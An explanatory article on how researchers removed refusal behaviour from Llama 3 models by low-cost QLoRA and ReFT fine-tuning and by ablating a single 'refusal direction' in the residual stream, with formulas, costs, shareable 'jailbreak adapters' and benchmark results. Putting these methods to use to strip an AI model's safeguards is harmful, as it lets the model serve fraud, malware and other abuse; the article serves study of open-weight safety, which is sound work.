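# Removing refusal behaviour from Llama 3 by fine-tuning and activation ablation

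## Llama 3, its refusal training and how refusals are counted

Llama 3 is a family of large language models that Meta released in April and July 2024. Meta trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a phishing scam. It also published the models' weights, the billions of trained numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone could download a copy and change it. Within three months of the April release, researchers and hobbyists had removed most of the refusals. Some used fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a small set of examples. Others found a single direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusal and erased it. Judging their results requires knowing how Meta trained the models to refuse and how the experimenters counted refusals.

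### The releases and Meta's safeguards

Meta released the first Llama 3 models on 18 April 2024 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Each size came as a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and as an Instruct model, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In the model card published with the weights, Meta says it trained the base models on over 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, and used public instruction datasets and more than 10 million human-annotated examples for the later training. Llama 3.1 followed on 23 July, with new versions of both sizes and a far larger model with 405 billion parameters, which Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) presented as a rival to the best closed models of the day. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page in the research group's index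 of model capability, ranks the largest model second of 67 at its release and 169th of 248 now.

Meta's fullest account of the safety training is its technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024). All its results come from the Llama 3.1 models, but the first experiments on removing refusals used the models released in April, so the report's figures are only a rough guide to those earlier models.

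The training proceeds in rounds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to sample prompts. In preference training, it sees a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. Meta mixed safety examples into both. Many used adversarial prompts, which ranged from blunt harmful requests to elaborate jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's training). Annotators wrote the example answers following Meta's guidelines, one of which covered the tone of refusals.

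Refusal training is easy to overdo. After feedback from developers, Meta set out to make Llama 3 "significantly less likely to falsely refuse" than Llama 2, released in 2023. Its engineers added borderline prompts to the training data. These resemble harmful requests but deserve an answer, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a best friend. The engineers then balanced the violation rate against the false refusal rate. The violation rate is the share of responses that break a safety policy, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. A model that refused everything would never violate a policy, but it would be useless. The 8B model needed a larger proportion of safety examples than the 70B to reach comparable safety, apparently because larger models are better at distinguishing borderline requests from harmful ones. Meta measured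 both rates on more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability, but its engineers acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce the numbers because the prompts are internal.

Safety training also comes after the base model has picked up most of its knowledge from its training text. The safety examples mainly add a tendency to decline certain requests. Although Meta filtered out websites heavy in personal information, adult content or material it ranked as harmful, the model may still have much of the knowledge it would need to answer those requests.

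When Meta (2024) announced the April models, it advised developers to filter all inputs and outputs, and released Llama Guard 2, a separate model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. With Llama 3.1, Meta released a successor, Llama Guard 3, and Prompt Guard, a small model designed to detect jailbreaks and instructions hidden in outside text. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) describes both as parts that developers can adapt to their own applications. In the Llama 3.1 model card, Meta repeats that developers should deploy the models only inside a larger system with extra guardrails.

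Llama Guard 3 is a Llama 3 8B model that Meta fine-tuned to recognise 13 categories of hazard, plus abuse of code-running tools. In English tests on the 405B model, using it to filter both prompts and answers cut violations by 86% and roughly doubled false refusals. Filtering answers alone cut violations by 75% and raised false refusals by 25%. In seven other languages, filtering both removed between 48% and 77% of violations. The filter was less effective on requests for help with cyberattacks than in the general English tests. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's suite of security tests, gives reductions of 50.4% for the 405B model and 53.9% for the 70B.

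### What open weights change

A company that serves a model over the internet controls all of these safeguards. It runs the filters and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. It can also fix a weakness overnight or close an abuser's account. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so whoever holds a copy has this control instead. Meta advertised this as a benefit, telling developers that they could train the models further and run them anywhere, even on a laptop, without sharing data with Meta.

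The filters, such as Llama Guard, are separate programs that a user can choose not to install, and the system prompt is text that the user can leave out. The effect of leaving out the prompt varies from model to model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on several models whose weights the researchers had edited to suppress refusal. On a standard set of harmful requests, an edited Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% when given its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content, and with 79.9% when given no system prompt. Edited Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied at about the same rate with or without their default prompt, and the two that were tested with Llama 2's stricter prompt still complied at about that rate.

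The only safeguard left is the safety training, which is built into the weights, and anyone who has the weights can edit them. Volkov (2024) concludes in *Badllama 3*, a paper from the research organisation Palisade Research, that releasing the weights compromises safety, however much effort the developer has put into the training.

Meta's licence lets people copy, modify and redistribute Llama 3, subject to a policy that forbids uses such as fraud, malware and the promotion of violence. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user is then contractually required to delete the model. But Meta has no technical means of deleting a file from someone else's disk, and releasing a safer version doesn't change existing copies of an earlier one. Meta accepted this for Llama 3.1 after its own tests suggested that the models gave attackers little beyond what is already available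 on the internet.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Some of the edits depend on how the model turns a request into an answer. Llama 3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 128,000, and represents each token as a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8B model and 8,192 in the 70B. The vectors then pass through 32 layers in the 8B model and 80 in the 70B. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running vector for each token is called the residual stream.

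Arditi and colleagues write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$. A layer then makes two additions:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_1^{(l)}, \dots, x_i^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention step, Attn, brings in information from the token and those before it. The MLP is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, chooses the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

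Layers only add to the stream, so what an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Many researchers suspect that models store concepts as directions in this space, where a direction is a fixed pattern across the thousands of entries. If $\hat{r}$ is a vector of length 1 along such a direction, the dot product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ gives the component of $x$ in that direction, and so how strongly the concept is present for that token.

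### Counting refusals

Showing that an edit has removed refusals requires a set of harmful requests and a judge, which is a rule, classifier or model that labels the answers. Three public test sets recur in the work on Llama 3. AdvBench, from 2023, has 500 harmful prompts and is perhaps the most cited, although Volkov notes that critics find it repetitive and of low quality. JailbreakBench has 100 prompts in ten categories, including harassment, malware and fraud. HarmBench has 510 prompts, 100 for developing a method and 410 for testing it. Experimenters often leave out the HarmBench prompts that ask for copyrighted text or come with a supporting document, so two HarmBench scores may be based on different prompts. Arditi and colleagues, for example, used 159 of the test prompts.

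The crudest way to count refusals is to search answers for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 12 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". A model's refusal rate is the share of prompts it declines. Phrase matching takes almost no computation and catches the stock refusals that models learn in training, but it does not measure whether the rest of an answer is coherent or harmful. The researchers therefore added a safety score, using Meta's filter Llama Guard 2 to label each answer safe or unsafe.

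Refusal can also be estimated more quickly, without generating any text. Llama 3 typically begins a refusal with "I cannot", so the probability $P$ that it assigns to "I" as its first token is a fair guide to whether it is about to refuse. Arditi and colleagues converted $P$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, which is above zero when "I" is more likely than all other first tokens combined. They used this measure to screen prompts and compare versions of an edit, and used the slower scores for the final results.

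Most papers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts for which a judge finds that the model did what the prompt asked. In Volkov's notation, with $N$ prompts $p_i$, each meant to elicit a forbidden behaviour $b_i$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{clf}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(p_i),\, b_i\big)$$

where $\mathrm{LLM}(p_i)$ is the model's answer and clf is the judge, which returns 1 if the answer matches the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The formula is standard and very little else is. Volkov counted 11 different evaluations in earlier work, eight of which used prompt sets of their own. Some had people read the answers, some matched phrases or used a text classifier, and the largest group asked a GPT model, each time with a different instruction. A success rate from one paper means little beside a rate from another until one has checked the prompts and the judge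 behind each, and a judge may also cope worse with edited models, as later researchers tested.

One exchange shows how far the scores can diverge. Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Llama 3 70B for concrete, irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat. The model replied that it was happy to help, but then said that no such evidence exists and that astronomy, geology and physics all confirm that the planet is roughly a sphere. It went on to list evidence for this, starting with ships that disappear over the horizon. The answer contains none of the 12 phrases, so phrase matching counts it as a non-refusal, and anyone who looked only at the refusal rate would have taken it as another sign of a dangerous model. Llama Guard 2 correctly labelled the answer safe. A judge of attack success ought to score it as a failure, since the user did not get what the prompt asked for.

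The opposite error also occurs. One reply from an edited Qwen 72B began with a statement that, as an AI language model, it could not assist with illegal activities, but then outlined how to carry out the requested activity. Phrase matching counted the reply as a refusal, while Llama Guard 2 classified it as unsafe.

Chance adds further uncertainty, because every test set is a small sample of the requests that someone might make. If a model refuses a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the standard error of that share is

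$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With JailbreakBench's 100 prompts, the standard error is about 2 percentage points when the refusal rate is 95% and 5 points when it is 50%. The conventional 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 60%. A fall in refusals from 95% to 5% is far too large to be due to chance, but 100 prompts are too few to separate two methods that score 85% and 90%. The formula also fails at the extremes. For a model that refuses all 100 prompts, it gives an error of zero, although the true refusal rate could easily be 97%. It also doesn't account for mistakes by the judge, which adding more prompts would not fix.

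Even a perfect count of refusals would not show whether the answers are any good. Volkov writes that the attack success rate measures "an attempt to reply, not the quality of reply", so a model that produces gibberish can score well on it. Arditi and colleagues describe an edited Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, that was asked for a tutorial on making a bomb. It wrote a confident one using household ingredients, with tips on making the result more colourful and more fragrant, and Llama Guard 2 labelled the tutorial safe. The model had complied, but its answer contained nothing dangerous. Removing refusals can expose only what a model already knows. Experimenters usually also test an edited model on mathematics and general knowledge to see whether the edit has damaged it, but a model can pass all these tests and still be of little use to someone planning harm.

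## Palisade Research's fine-tuning of Llama 3 in July 2024

On 1 July 2024, less than eleven weeks after Meta released the first Llama 3 models, Volkov published *Badllama 3*. He had removed most refusals from the 8B and 70B Instruct models for less than $2.50 of computing each. He began the work as a four-week project for an AI alignment course run by the training organisation BlueDot, and was a runner-up for a research prize there. He compared three methods. QLoRA and representation fine-tuning (ReFT) train the model on example questions and answers. Directional ablation erases one direction in the model's activations and needs no training.

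### Why a short fine-tune is enough

Most of the computing that goes into a language model is spent on learning to predict text. Volkov estimates that this took more than 100 GPU-years for Llama 65B, a Meta model from 2023, meaning that a single graphics processor would have needed over a century. Fine-tuning keeps the result of all that work. It starts from the finished weights $W_0$ and looks for a change $\Delta W$ that makes the model behave differently. Each training example has a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$. The training program measures how probable the model finds each token of the answer, given everything before it, and adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities:

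$$\min_{\Delta W}\; -\sum_{t} \log p_{W_0+\Delta W}\big(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\big)$$

Safety training works in much the same way. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta describes its safety fine-tuning as similar to its general fine-tuning, and for Llama 3 it mixed safety examples into the ordinary training rounds. Refusal is therefore also a learned change to the weights, and further training can counteract it without finding and reversing Meta's update. The new training only has to make the model more likely to begin an answer than to begin with "I cannot".

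Training a model to answer everything is also easier than the training Meta had to do, because the model does not have to learn to separate harmful requests from borderline ones.

Volkov assumed from earlier research that a modest dataset would be enough to align or misalign a model. He used two private datasets from Palisade's earlier work on Llama 2, one with about 18,000 low-quality question-and-answer pairs and the other with about 5,000 better ones, which came from *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023). Even 5,000 may be far more than necessary, since the research organisation FAR.AI, in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, removed safeguards from a range of Llama models with 51 harmful requests and compliant responses. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?*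 also describes research in which fine-tuning Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 compromised their safety even when the user did not intend it.

### LoRA, QLoRA and ReFT

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a great deal of memory. For each weight, the computer must store its value, its gradient (how much and in which direction to change it) and the running averages that the training program uses to smooth those changes. For a model with 65 billion parameters, this takes more than 780 GB, or about 12 bytes per parameter, according to *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023). The A100, the processor that Volkov used, has at most 80 GB.

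LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights frozen. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed that the change a model needs for a new task is usually simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices. If a weight matrix $W_0$ turns an input $x$ into an output $h$, LoRA computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

where $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is called the rank and is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Matrix $A$ condenses the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them into a correction to the output. Training begins with $B$ set to zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before, and only $A$ and $B$ change from then on.

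Some attention matrices in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights each. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ each contain $4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers per matrix instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.8%. This makes the correction less flexible, because it can only combine 16 fixed patterns, but for many tasks the limit hardly matters. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough to adapt the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though its matrices would have allowed a rank of 12,288. If refusal is also a simple behaviour, a low-rank correction should be able to offset it, and Volkov's results are consistent with that.

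LoRA still has to keep the frozen weights in memory, and a 70B model's weights take up about 140 GB at the usual 16 bits each. QLoRA cuts this to about a quarter by storing them at 4 bits. Whenever a calculation needs a weight matrix, the software converts it back to 16 bits, then adds the contribution of $A$ and $B$, which stay at 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65B model this way in under 48 GB and found no loss of performance compared with full 16-bit training. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of fine-tuning for finance, reports about 43 GB for Llama 3 70B and about 8 GB for Llama 3 8B, so either fits on one processor.

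Engineers developed these techniques to make ordinary customisation affordable, not to attack models. The same is true of the more efficient memory handling that, according to Volkov, cut training time by a further factor of eight.

ReFT leaves the weights alone and learns to edit the residual stream while the model runs. In the version that Volkov used, the edit to a token's vector $h$ is

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}\big(Mh + b - Rh\big)$$

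The rows of $R$ are a few perpendicular directions, and $Rh$ gives the components of $h$ along them. Training finds $R$, the matrix $M$ and the vector $b$. The edit replaces those components with $Mh + b$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. It applies only at certain layers and to certain tokens of the prompt, whereas a LoRA correction acts on every token. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to fine-tune models while preserving refusals, points out that the formula does not prevent the edit from moving a vector within the part of the space involved in refusal.

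ReFT is attractive because it trains few parameters. *ReFT* (2024) reports that the method scored higher than LoRA on common-sense tests of Llama 3 8B while training parameters equal to 0.026% of the model, compared with 0.7% for LoRA.

### Refusals before and after

Volkov measured attack success on HarmBench, whose 400 text-only prompts consist of 200 stand-alone requests, 100 with a supporting passage and 100 that ask for copyrighted material. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, tested candidate judges, which decide whether an attack has succeeded, on awkward cases such as answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. They found that many of the judges in earlier papers handled these cases badly. They also fixed the length of the answers, because they found that length alone could change a success rate based on phrase matching by up to 30%.

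The attack success rates for each category, in per cent, were as follows. The three figures for the modified models are for QLoRA, ReFT and directional ablation, in that order.

| Category (prompts) | 8B original | 8B modified | 70B original | 70B modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological (56) | 4 | 96 / 96 / 98 | 7 | 96 / 96 / 100 |
| Cybercrime (67) | 18 | 87 / 93 / 94 | 39 | 100 / 81 / 99 |
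| Harassment (25) | 0 | 96 / 96 / 92 | 8 | 100 / 88 / 80 |
| Misinformation (65) | 23 | 97 / 92 / 97 | 40 | 94 / 78 / 97 |
| Other illegal activities (65) | 3 | 95 / 94 / 91 | 6 | 97 / 95 / 88 |
| General harm (22) | 14 | 86 / 91 / 86 | 9 | 91 / 77 / 91 |
| Copyright (100) | 27 | 17 / 2 / 27 | 33 | 32 / 1 / 38 |

Volkov gives only percentages, but his unrounded figures imply the number of prompts in each category. These numbers add up to 400, the size of HarmBench's full text set, although he writes in an appendix that he left the prompts with supporting passages for later. Outside copyright, the original 8B complied with 34 of 300 prompts, or 11%. After modification it complied with 280 to 282, so the methods performed about equally on this model. The modified 70B complied with 290 prompts after QLoRA, 282 after directional ablation and 260 after ReFT. The 30-prompt gap between QLoRA and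 ReFT is too wide to be explained by the choice of prompts, but there is only one result per method, and a second ReFT run might have scored better. The smaller categories are even less informative, since a single general-harm prompt changes that category's score by 4.5 percentage points.

The original 70B complied with 64 of the 300 prompts (21%), almost twice the rate of the original 8B. Nearly all of the difference came from cybercrime, where the 70B complied with 39% of prompts and the 8B with 18%, and from misinformation, where the rates were 40% and 23%. Greater skill probably doesn't explain the gap, since the judge counts any real attempt as compliance, including malware that would not run. Nor do larger models generally comply more; Mazeika and colleagues found, across 33 models and defences, that resistance to attack did not depend on size. Fine-tuning therefore had less refusal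 to remove from the 70B in these two categories. The right baseline for a modified 70B's cybercrime score of 100% is the 39% that anyone could get from Meta's own version, rather than zero.

The copyright results differ from almost all the others in the table. HarmBench checks whether answers to copyright prompts reproduce the protected text, so a model that complies but has not memorised the passage still fails. Directional ablation on the 70B model raised the success rate from 33% to 38%, the only increase from removing refusals. ReFT cut the rate to 2% on the 8B model and 1% on the 70B. The original models could reproduce passages that the ReFT versions mostly did not, which suggests that ReFT changed more than refusal behaviour.

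### What the minutes and dollars measure

*Badllama 3* reports that standard fine-tuning with QLoRA on one A100 takes five minutes for the 8B model and 45 minutes for the 70B. Volkov puts the cost at most cloud providers at under $0.50 for the 8B and under $2.50 for the 70B. The 8B could also be fine-tuned in 30 minutes on the weaker processor available for free through Colab, Google's online programming service.

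The abstract gives lower figures, one minute for the 8B and 30 minutes for the 70B. These appear to come from the newer methods, ReFT and directional ablation, but Volkov does not say which one. He also writes that the newer methods cut computing time by a factor of three to five. The 8B's drop from five minutes to one fits that claim, but the 70B's drop from 45 minutes to 30 is a reduction of only a third. A chart of each method's running time would have resolved this, but Volkov left it to future work. The figures of five and 45 minutes are safer to quote.

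These times include only processor time. They leave out writing or collecting thousands of examples, which Palisade had already done for its earlier projects, and the failed runs that usually come before a successful one. For someone starting from nothing, that labour would cost far more than the electricity and hardware, though it only has to be done once.

### Did the models lose ability?

Volkov reports "minimal performance degradation" from all three methods. He tested this on six standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics, and his tables support the claim on five. The scores below are percentages, with the modified models again in the order QLoRA, ReFT, directional ablation.

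| Benchmark | 8B original | 8B modified | 70B original | 70B modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 62.6 | 61.8 / 61.2 / 61.6 | 73.6 | 71.7 / 71.7 / 72.9 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 82.2 | 80.7 / 80.9 / 79.3 | 84.8 | 85.4 / 85.1 / 84.8 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 58.0 | 57.5 / 59.3 / 56.0 | 72.3 | 74.3 / 74.3 / 72.8 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 50.1 | 47.5 / 49.5 / 49.5 | 59.9 | 59.4 / 59.6 / 57.9 |
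| WinoGrande (common sense) | 68.2 | 72.7 / 72.5 / 69.7 | 77.5 | 78.0 / 76.8 / 77.5 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 76.0 | 67.6 / 70.4 / 71.4 | 91.6 | 87.0 / 83.8 / 92.5 |

GSM8K, a set of multi-step word problems, was the exception. Five of the six modified models scored lower than the originals, and only the 70B with directional ablation maintained its score. QLoRA lowered the 8B's score by 8.3 points, and ReFT lowered the 70B's by 7.7.

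How much of this is real depends on how precise the tests were. To save time, Volkov used shortened benchmarks from *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), which picked 100 representative questions from each benchmark and estimated the full score from the answers. The estimates were off by about 2 points on average, and on MMLU almost never by more than 4. An error of that size matters little when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but a lot when looking for slight damage to a single model. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested several ways of shortening benchmarks, including this one, and found that ranking two similar models correctly at least 80% of the time often takes as many as 250 questions.

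Volkov's results give a rough idea of the noise. The 8B gained 4.5 points on WinoGrande after QLoRA, though training on harmful requests seems unlikely to improve its common sense. The smaller GSM8K losses may therefore be noise too. The two largest are harder to dismiss, as is the fact that five of the six changes went in the same direction. The most likely explanation is a modest loss of mathematical ability, at least for the two methods that involve training, though the loss could be anywhere from a couple of points to more than ten.

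ReFT's known weakness at arithmetic probably doesn't explain the 70B's loss. ReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic in the original tests, but there both methods were being used to teach models arithmetic. *ReFT* suggests that the effect of the method's edits fades over long answers, which should also make them less damaging. On the 8B, QLoRA lost more points than ReFT did. Volkov calls his benchmarking of ReFT "brittle" and planned to improve it.

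The six benchmarks do not cover answers to harmful requests. Volkov judged that these answers looked reasonable "to the naked eye" and put off comparing their quality properly with the original models'.

### A small file that others can use

With all three methods, the change to the model fits in a file of less than 100 MB, which Volkov calls a "jailbreak adapter". For LoRA, the file contains the matrices $A$ and $B$. The adapters in *FinLoRA*, for example, have 4.7 million trained parameters for Llama 3 8B and 22.3 million for the 70B, which take up roughly 9 MB and 45 MB at 16 bits each. The full models take up about 16 GB and 140 GB.

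Once someone with the examples and the skill has trained an adapter, anyone who has the matching Llama model can download the adapter and add it to their copy without doing any training. The examples can stay private, as Volkov's did, because the adapter doesn't contain them. Users can also merge a LoRA adapter into the weights by computing $W_0 + BA$ and saving the result, which gives a model of the same size and speed as the original.

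Adapters are also a normal way to share legitimate work. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 customised versions of GPT-3 would take up 35 TB as full copies but only 354 GB as one model with 100 adapters. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that a growing number of high-quality adapters are publicly available on sites such as Hugging Face. A website that hosts thousands of adapters would have to run and test each one to find out whether it teaches a model to write legal summaries or to stop refusing, because the file's size and format don't show this.

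### The follow-up and the forecast

Volkov announced a new version of the paper for 12 August 2024. It was to include evaluations that others could reproduce, his own test of directional ablation (he had used weights supplied by Arditi and colleagues), the missing chart of running times, results on two more sets of harmful prompts and the comparison of answer quality. The new version does not seem to have appeared. In January 2026 the public record of Volkov's paper still listed only the version of 1 July 2024, and Palisade's page for *Badllama 3* links to nothing newer. The course summary had listed reproducible evaluations among the project's main contributions, but without the datasets or the evaluation code, outsiders can repeat the general approach but can't check the numbers.

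He also predicted that the cost of removing safety training could fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025. Nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the experiment on the same models with the same judge. FAR.AI's success with 51 examples shows that far less data can be enough, but it is not a measurement of cost. A further drop would make little practical difference. A tenfold cut would lower the price of modifying the 70B model from $2.50 to 25 cents, and anyone unwilling to pay $2.50 could already have used someone else's adapter.

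## Removing refusal by erasing one direction in the activations

Volkov took his directional-ablation models from another group, which had announced the method two months earlier. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a forum post of 27 April, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that chat models from several companies rely on one direction in the residual stream to refuse. Erasing that direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The group had results for both sizes of Llama 3, which Meta had released nine days before the post.

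### From forum post to conference paper

The project began in a mentoring programme for AI alignment research, supervised by Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. The group first looked for a refusal circuit, the neurons and attention heads that together produce a refusal. Standard methods gave them a rough outline of one but little insight. They then studied the vectors passed between these components. They guessed that a wide range of harmful requests trigger the same internal signal, which puts the model into a refusing mode for the rest of its answer. If so, erasing the signal should stop the model refusing, and inserting it into a harmless conversation should make the model refuse.

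Many of the tools already existed. In the post, Arditi and colleagues credit Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 added a "harmfulness" direction to Vicuna 13B, an early chat model, and raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues also found a refusal direction that year. Using it changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but subtracting it did not stop refusals in ordinary conversation. Arditi and colleagues added the credits only after readers complained that the post neglected earlier work. The post's own contributions were a way of switching off refusal in open-ended answers, which worked on many models, and a way of making the change permanent.

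Arditi and colleagues published the full paper on 17 June 2024 and last revised it on 30 October. Between those dates, they presented it at a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and it later appeared in the main programme of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. The paper covers 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

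### Finding candidate directions

The search for a direction needs only two sets of prompts, one of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. The researchers run the model on both, record the residual stream, average the vectors for each set and subtract one average from the other. With $H$ for the harmful set, $B$ for the harmless set and $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ for the vector of token $i$ entering layer $l$ on prompt $t$,

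$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

This is the difference-in-means vector. Its direction shows how the model's average activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and its length shows how much they differ.

The residual stream activations for a single request reflect its topic, wording and length. Averaging over many requests reduces the influence of these individual details, and subtracting one set's average from the other's cancels what the two sets share, such as being instructions in English.

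Arditi and colleagues took the vectors from the few fixed marker tokens that chat software adds after each request to show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Since the same markers follow every request, any difference between their vectors must come from information that the attention steps have carried over from the request. The markers are also the last tokens the model processes before it chooses the first word of its answer.

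When the group plotted the vectors from Gemma 7B, harmful and harmless requests formed two clusters in the middle and later layers. The vectors varied most along the direction from one cluster to the other, and from a certain layer onwards this direction nearly matched the difference-in-means vector. So the distinction between the two kinds of request is prominent in the model's activations, which helps explain why such a simple calculation finds it.

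The calculation can't show what the direction represents. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in several ways, so the vector might reflect harm, danger, an inclination to refuse, or just a difference in tone. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same formula to Llama 3.1 8B but groups the prompts by whether the model refused them, which is a slightly different contrast. With either grouping, the vector is only a candidate for the refusal direction until someone changes it inside a running model and observes the effect.

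### Adding and removing a direction

Arditi and colleagues made two kinds of change. In activation addition, they add the difference-in-means vector to the residual stream of every token, at the layer where they found it:

$$x' = x + r$$

In directional ablation, they first scale the vector to length 1, which gives $\hat{r} = r/\lVert r\rVert$. They then subtract from each activation its component along $\hat{r}$:

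$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

The method erases the direction from the activations for every token at every layer, before and after the attention step, so that no later layer can add it back.

A model with two-number vectors is enough to show the arithmetic. Let $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1 because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, and let the activation be $x = (2, 1)$. The component of $x$ along $\hat{r}$ is the dot product:

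$$\hat{r}^{\top}x = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$$

The part of $x$ that lies along the direction is therefore $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$, and subtracting it gives

$$x' = (2, 1) - (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

The new vector has no component along $\hat{r}$, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$, so ablating it again would change nothing. The part of the original vector at right angles to $\hat{r}$ is unchanged. Ablation removes one of the two dimensions in this example, but Llama 3's activations have thousands, so removing one leaves nearly all of the space intact.

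Adding $r$ to an activation increases its component along the direction. If $r$ has length 1, the same activation becomes $(2.6, 1.8)$, and its component rises from 2 to 3.

Ablation removes only the component an activation has along $\hat{r}$, whereas subtracting $r$ shifts every activation by the same amount, even if it has no such component. For example, suppose a harmless request has the activation $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose component along $\hat{r}$ is zero. Ablation leaves it unchanged, but subtraction turns it into $(0.2, -1.4)$, whose component is $-1$, a value that may never have occurred in training. In real models, harmless requests also have a component close to zero along the refusal direction, so ablation has little effect on ordinary conversation. This was one of the researchers' reasons for trying it.

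### What a chosen direction must do

The formula gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and marker token, or more than a hundred for Llama 3 8B. Most are useless, because the early layers don't yet represent what the request means and the late layers are already producing the wording of the response. For the April post, the group chose the candidate that reduced refusals the most. For the paper, Arditi and colleagues added requirements and tested the candidates on prompts they had left out of the averages.

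Removing the direction must stop the model refusing harmful requests. On its own this is a weak requirement, because an edit that reduced the model to gibberish would meet it too. Adding the direction must also make the model refuse harmless requests, which a merely damaged model would have no reason to do in fluent sentences. Finally, removing the direction must leave the model's behaviour on harmless requests almost as it was. To check this, the researchers compared the probabilities that the original and the altered model assign to the next token. The usual measure of the gap between two such sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

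$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge.

Meeting these requirements is evidence that the direction helps cause refusal. A direction could separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly and still play no part in refusal. But if refusals disappear when the researchers remove the direction and appear when they add it, refusal must depend on that direction or something closely tied to it.

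### What happened to the refusals

In their main test, Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Before any change, 95 of the model's answers contained a stock refusal phrase (a refusal score of 0.95), and Llama Guard 2 labelled 97 safe (a safety score of 0.97). Ablating the direction reduced the refusal score to 0.01 and the safety score to 0.15.

The two scores do not fall by the same amount. Only one answer contained a refusal phrase, but the filter passed 15, so at least 14 answers contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything the filter flagged as harmful. Some may resemble the edited 70B's reply about the flat Earth. Others may be attempts too vague or inept for the filter to flag.

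Ablation also greatly reduced refusals in the other model families, even though different companies had trained them separately, with different data and different rules about what to refuse. In the later HarmBench tests on Llama 2, results varied more, and compliance depended heavily on the system prompt.

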